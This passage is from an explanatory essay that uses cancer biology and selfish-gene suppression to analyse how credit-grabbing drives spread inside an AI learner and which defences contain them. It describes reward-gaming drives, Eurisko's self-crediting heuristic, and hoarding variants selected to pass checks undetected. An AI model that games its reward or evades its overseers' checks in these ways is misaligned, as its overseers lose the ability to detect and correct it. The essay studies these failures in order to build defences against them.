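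A drive can still affect what the supervisor sees. If it makes a bad delivery look good, the supervisor mistakenly rewards the delivery, and the learning rule correctly credits the drive with that reward.

Agents that keep written notes are more exposed. Suppose a language model rewrites the robot's notes each night and keeps those that the day's log lists as helpful. A note reading "after a good day, add this note to the list" could arise by accident during rewriting, and it would do what H59 did. A log that the agent cannot edit would prevent this, but notes that happened to be open on good days would still receive credit.

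### Whether the other drives can suppress it

For the other drives to act like a parliament, a drive that suppresses a grabber must gain share. Suppose a grabber reduces every other drive's credit by 30 percent, and suppressing it reduces the suppressor's credit by 5 percent. If the suppressor protects only the jobs on which it is active, it keeps 95 percent of its normal credit while the others keep 70. It then grows 1.36 times as fast as the others, the same factor as for Scott and West's suppressor. If it protects every job, it alone loses the 5 percent and shrinks relative to the others, as the habit of unplugging the supervisor's camera did.

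This problem rarely arises in a genetic population, because only some animals carry a suppressor, and they get most of the benefit. A single agent has no separate bodies, but its jobs could serve the same purpose if different drives were active on different jobs.

Leigh's majority is powerful partly because a suppressor can arise at any of thousands of genes. If a robot has only three drives of equal size and one of them grabs credit, the cabal is a third of the whole. For a d of 0.6, Scott and West's formula then gives an average distortion of 0.3, twelve times the figure for a cabal of 4 percent. They found the formula less reliable for large cabals, so this is only a rough guide. An agent whose drives consist of many separate habits has more places for a suppressor to arise. It would still tolerate a grabber that causes the other drives a 3 percent loss if suppression causes a 5 percent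 loss.

Eurisko's own heuristics did not suppress H59, so Lenat had to intervene. While the program worked on a war game, he also went through its results about every 12 hours and removed heuristics he judged invalid. Eurisko once wrote a heuristic that might have done this job, a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be removed. The rule was itself machine-made, and Eurisko chose it as one of the first to eliminate.

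## Containing selection inside a learner: the lesson of cancer

Animals have a problem like Eurisko's with their own cells, but evolution has given them defences against it.

The cells of a body meet the conditions for natural selection. They differ because division introduces mutations, they pass those mutations to their daughter cells, and some mutations make a cell divide more often or die less readily. The descendants of such a cell form a clone that spreads and displaces neighbouring cells. Biologists call this somatic evolution because it occurs among somatic cells, meaning all cells except sperm, eggs and the cells that produce them. Cancer is its best-known result. Pepper, Sprouffske and Maley (2007), in *Animal Cell Differentiation Patterns Suppress Somatic Evolution*, point out that traits that help a cell compete inside a body generally harm the body.

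Frank and Nowak (2004) say in *Problems of somatic mutation and cancer* that the spread of mutations depends on the mutation rate, the number of divisions in a cell's history, and how cell lineages compete. These correspond roughly to the revision rate u, the number of updates, and the advantage σ in the two-type model. The match between the mutation rate and u is the loosest, because mutation in a body matters mainly for producing dangerous cells, whereas u is the rate at which an existing drive loses its habits.

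### Selection in healthy tissue

For *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations in normal human skin* (2015), Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues took 234 small samples of eyelid skin from four people aged 55 to 73. Surgeons had removed the skin because it drooped, but it was otherwise normal. The researchers sequenced 74 genes linked to cancer and found 3,760 mutations. They estimated that 18 to 32 percent of the cells carried a mutation that selection had favoured, with about 140 such mutations per square centimetre.

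The method relies on mutations that leave a gene's protein unchanged. These probably make no difference to the cell, so their number shows how many mutations to expect without selection. In a later study of the oesophagus, mutations that cut a protein short turned up about 8.6 times as often as expected. So about 88 percent of them (7.6 out of every 8.6) had reached a detectable size because selection favoured them.

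*Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age* (Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues, 2018) covered 844 samples from nine organ donors aged 20 to 75. In the three donors under 40, 1 to 6 percent of the cells had a mutation in the gene NOTCH1. In five of the six older donors, the figure was about 30 to 80 percent. Yet only about 10 percent of the corresponding cancers have a NOTCH1 mutation. The gene TP53 is mutated in over 90 percent of those cancers but in only 5 to 10 percent of normal cells on average. A mutation's share of a tissue is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is, and the same may be true of a drive's share of control.

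Some researchers think selection explains less of this than it seems. One analysis found that chance alone fits the clone sizes in the eyelid data well. Hall, Jones and Hall (2019), in *Relating evolutionary selection and mutant clonal dynamics in normal epithelia*, reply that clone sizes cannot rule out selection once a model includes the limited room clones have to grow. Schenck, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Homeostasis limits keratinocyte evolution*, simulated skin and concluded that many large clones may have started earlier in life. But an early start would enlarge clones whether or not their mutations change proteins, so it does not explain why protein-changing mutations are so common.

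### A line of cells with one source

The gut lining and the skin replace their cells constantly, which gives selection many chances to act. Cairns (1975), in *Mutation selection and the natural history of cancer*, argued that long-lived animals could not survive unless something protected these tissues from the selection of fitter variant cells. One of the three possible mechanisms he discussed is to confine stem cells, the long-lived cells that replenish a tissue, to small separate compartments, so that a fitter cell has few others to displace. Another is that a dividing stem cell keeps the original strands of its DNA and passes the new copies, with any errors, to a daughter cell that will soon die. This idea is still controversial, according to *Variation of mutational burden in healthy human tissues suggests non-random strand segregation*, partly because nobody has found how a cell would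 recognise the older strand.

Nowak, Michor and Iwasa (2003), in *The linear process of somatic evolution*, modelled a sheltered source as a row of cells with a stem cell at the left end:

1. A cell divides. Cells of a faster type do so more often.
2. One daughter stays in place and the other takes the next place to the right.
3. Every cell further right moves along by one place, and the cell at the right end dies.

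Suppose a mutation arises in the second place of a row of ten, and the mutant divides ten times as fast as normal cells. Its descendants soon fill every place to its right, but they cannot displace the stem cell. Each time the stem cell divides, it pushes the whole clone one place to the right, and the normal cells that build up behind the clone do the same. If a normal cell divides once a day on average, the clone is gone after about 2.8 days, however fast the mutants divide.

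A mutation in the stem cell always takes over in this model, even if it slows division. A mutation in a random cell therefore has a 10 percent chance of taking over a row of ten, whatever its effect on growth. In a well-mixed population of ten, where a new cell can replace any other, a mutant that divides 50 percent faster has a 34 percent chance of taking over, and one that divides 10 percent more slowly has a 6 percent chance. The row thus protects against cells that grow too fast but does less to remove defective ones. This matters because many harmful mutations make a cell more likely to die, so competition between cells removes them, as Michor, Frank and colleagues (2003) explain in *Somatic selection for and against cancer*.

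The lining of the colon consists of millions of tiny pits called crypts, and *Fixation and Spread of Somatic Mutations in Adult Human Colonic Epithelium* estimates that each has about seven active stem cells. A mutated stem cell that replaces all the others in its crypt takes several years to do so. With so few competitors, chance strongly affects which cell takes over. In a well-mixed group of seven, a mutant that divides 10 percent more slowly than the others still takes over about one time in ten. The mutation then stays mostly inside that crypt, because only about 0.7 percent of crypts split in two each year. Mutations that promote cancer speed up both the takeover and the splitting.

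Pepper and colleagues simulated tissues in which stem cells feed a series of short-lived stages. The cells of each stage divide and become the next stage, and the last stage dies. Mutations outside the stem cells never took over, however large their advantage. Each added stage roughly halved the risk that the cells' average rate of division would double in a given time, because a tissue with more stages needs fewer stem cells. But going from one stage to two sped up evolution, because the stem cells divided more in total. If the short-lived cells could renew themselves, the risk was 1.86 times as high. A mutation that stops cells from moving on to the next stage can create a new self-renewing population, which selection can then act on.

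### Removing damaged cells

The TP53 gene makes a protein that stops a cell from dividing, or kills it, when its DNA is damaged. Interest in this defence grew because of Peto's paradox: more cells should mean more chances for cancer, yet cancer risk does not rise with size across species. Caulin, Graham and colleagues (2015), in *Solutions to Peto's paradox revealed by mathematical modelling and cross-species cancer gene analysis*, note that whales have about a thousand times as many cells as humans, and humans about a thousand times as many as mice. Within a species, larger individuals do have a higher risk, and *Variable Gene Copy Number in Cancer-Related Pathways Is Associated With Cancer Prevalence Across Mammals* still calls the overall relationship unclear.

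Caulin and colleagues found that a two- to threefold fall in the mutation rate could make up for a whale's extra cells. Such a small fall could be enough if a cancer needs several mutations in one line of cells. If it needs six, the risk rises with roughly the sixth power of the mutation rate, so cutting that rate by a factor of 3.2 cancels a thousandfold increase in cells.

Elephants may suppress cancer in another way. *TP53 copy number expansion is associated with the evolution of increased body size* reports that they have 20 copies of TP53, and that their cells die unusually readily after DNA damage. But Nunney (2022), in *Cancer suppression and the evolution of multiple retrogene copies of TP53 in elephants*, notes that 14 of the 19 extra copies encode at most 88 of the protein's original 390 amino acids, and concludes that the copies probably spread by chance. A copy that spread by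 chance could still be useful, and *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* identifies one that triggers cell death. It also cites a survey that found no malignant tumours in 35 African elephants, but a survey that small would find none about one time in six even if 5 percent of elephants had them.

### Five defences for a learner

These defences have rough counterparts in a learner. Suppose the workshop robot has a hoarding drive that grows 1.1 times as fast as the other drives combined and starts with 0.1 percent of control. In the two-type model, hoarding is the favoured drive and all the others are the background. With no revision, hoarding has 10.5 percent of control after 50 updates and 93 percent after 100.

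| Defence in the body | Counterpart in the robot | Change in the model | Hoarding's share after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | σ = 1.1, u = 0 | 93% |
| Each body starts from a single cell | Restart from a stored copy every 50 updates | 50 updates at a time instead of 100 | 10.5%, just before a restart |
| A protected source that seldom divides | Only one update in ten changes the lasting copy | 10 updates instead of 100 | 0.26% |
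| Limits on division | No drive may grow more than 5 percent faster than the rest | σ falls to 1.05 | 12% |
| Death of damaged cells | Checks remove 10 percent of hoarding habits per update | u rises to 0.1 | 0.04% |
| Competition from neighbours | 30 percent of updates rehearse earlier jobs, on which the other drives grow 1.3 times as fast as hoarding | average σ falls to 0.99 | 0.03% |

**Restarting.** A child does not inherit the mutations in its parents' skin. It grows from one fertilised egg, so a variant is either absent or present in every cell, where it affects the whole body. A stored copy of the robot preserves a mixture. If hoarding had 0.1 percent of control when the developer made the copy, every restart brings it back at 0.1 percent. An agent with written notes could come closer to the biological case by restarting from a few notes that a person has read. Either way, the robot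 loses whatever else it learned since the copy was made.

Tissues keep chains of cell division short by having stem cells divide rarely. If a cell's descendants double ten times, one stem cell division yields 1,024 working cells. A developer could similarly keep a lasting copy of the robot that seldom changes, and let temporary copies learn on the job before deleting them. Hoarding could then take over a temporary copy without lasting effect. But if the lasting copy absorbs whichever notes the temporary copies found most useful, a hoarding note can enter it that way. This corresponds to the mutation that creates a new self-renewing population in the simulations of Pepper and colleagues.

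The ends of a human cell's chromosomes shorten at each division, and most cells stop dividing after roughly 50 divisions. Fifty doublings would still produce about 10¹⁵ cells, more than a human body contains, so the limit helps mainly when many of the cells also die. Daughter cells inherit the number of divisions remaining, so a clone cannot avoid the limit by splitting up. Hoarding, however, could get around a cap on each habit's growth by spreading across many habits that each stay under the cap. The cap would also slow useful drives.

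Checks will sometimes remove good habits too. If they remove 10 percent of hoarding habits and 5 percent of the others at each update, hoarding again grows about 4 percent faster than the rest.

**Rehearsal.** The closest parallel to policing by neighbours is in the oesophagus. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium but impair tumor growth* found that the clones that colonise healthy tissue hinder tumours. *Cancer as a disease of old age* speculates that losing NOTCH1 leaves cells well adapted to their surroundings, so that a further mutation would benefit them less. Rehearsing earlier tasks has a similar effect, because it keeps reinforcing the drives that a new drive would have to displace. In the example, hoarding shrinks if more than about 27 percent of updates are rehearsal. The image networks described earlier retained an old task by rehearsing only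 a small fraction of its images. Rehearsal also preserves any unwanted drive that earned reward on the earlier tasks.

The arithmetic of Peto's paradox suggests that several defences together can be much stronger than one. If three checks each miss a hoarding habit 10 percent of the time, and they fail independently, all three miss it one time in a thousand. Halving each miss rate makes that one in 8,000. The checks are not independent if they all read the same log, because all three will miss a habit that leaves no trace in it.

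### Drives that escape

A defence that kills some cells gives an advantage to cells that resist it. According to *Cancer as a disease of old age*, low-dose radiation made losing TP53 advantageous in the oesophagus of mice, but the loss was not advantageous in healthy young tissue. Damaged cells with a working TP53 gene stop dividing or die, while those without one keep dividing. *Molecular damage in cancer* describes the same problem in treatment, where therapy can select for cells that have lost the gene's protection, making the remaining cancer drug-resistant and more dangerous.

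The same thing happens in the two-type model. Suppose a variant of hoarding always passes the checks but grows 5 percent more slowly than ordinary hoarding. Without checks, ordinary hoarding would displace it. With checks that remove 10 percent of ordinary hoarding per update, the variant is multiplied by 1.045 each update and ordinary hoarding by 0.99. If the variant starts with 0.1 percent of control, it reaches 93 percent after about 217 updates. The checks double the time to a takeover, but the hoarding that takes over is a kind they cannot detect.

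The pressure to escape the checks depends on how much they remove. Like any self-protecting drive, the variant gains ground only if protecting itself slows its growth by less than the checks would. At a removal rate of 2 percent, the variant above would lose ground to ordinary hoarding, but ordinary hoarding would then spread at about 8 percent per update. A developer who relies on checks alone therefore has to choose between a drive that the checks can detect and one that they can't.

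Restarting an agent from a stored copy it cannot edit does not select for drives that resist restarting, because the restart resets every drive. That selection pressure returns when the developer replaces the stored copy with a more recent version of the agent, because drives that are common at that moment get a larger share of the new copy.

### What a lone learner lacks

Bodies have these defences because bodies competed with one another. Pepper and colleagues argue that multicellular organisms could not have emerged as working wholes until selection between organisms had produced ways to suppress selection between cells. A lone learner has not been through selection against other learners, so nothing rewards it for restraining its own drives. A drive that restrained the others would spread only if the benefit went to it alone, as with the suppressors of selfish genes. Someone therefore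 has to build the defences into the learner.

Developers could let agents compete, for instance by training 20 robots, copying the best five and repeating. This would favour defences only against failures that appear before the robots are compared. Hoarding has less than 2 percent of control after 30 updates, so a robot with a hoarding drive would look almost the same as one without it if compared then. Human cancer has a similar pattern. Pepper and colleagues expect the remaining harm from somatic evolution to appear mostly in old age, when it has little effect on how many children a person has.

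A body also has little need for its skin cells to improve, whereas a learner may improve through the selection that these defences suppress. The immune system is an exception, because the cells that produce antibodies mutate rapidly and compete to bind an infection. They do this in small, temporary sites within the lymph nodes and similar organs. A learner could likewise confine strong selection to a few kinds of task, though a drive that spread there might still carry over to others.

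The right amount of selection depends on which changes are common. *Should tissue structure suppress or amplify selection to minimize cancer risk?* makes this point about mutations, since a tissue structure that blocks fast-growing cells also protects slow-growing defective ones. In an agent, strong selection is useful if most revisions make a drive worse at earning reward, because it removes them, but weak selection is safer if the main danger is a drive that earns reward at the expense of the rest of the agent.

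A single trained network may not support all of these defences. Greaves (2012), in *Cancer stem cells as 'units of selection'*, describes stem-like cells as the units that drive a cancer's evolution, because they live long and can keep multiplying. Circuits in a network do not form lineages as these cells do, so a protected source makes sense only for copies of the whole agent or for notes that it copies. Rehearsal needs only a store of old jobs, but targeted removal and limits on growth require someone to identify the drives first.
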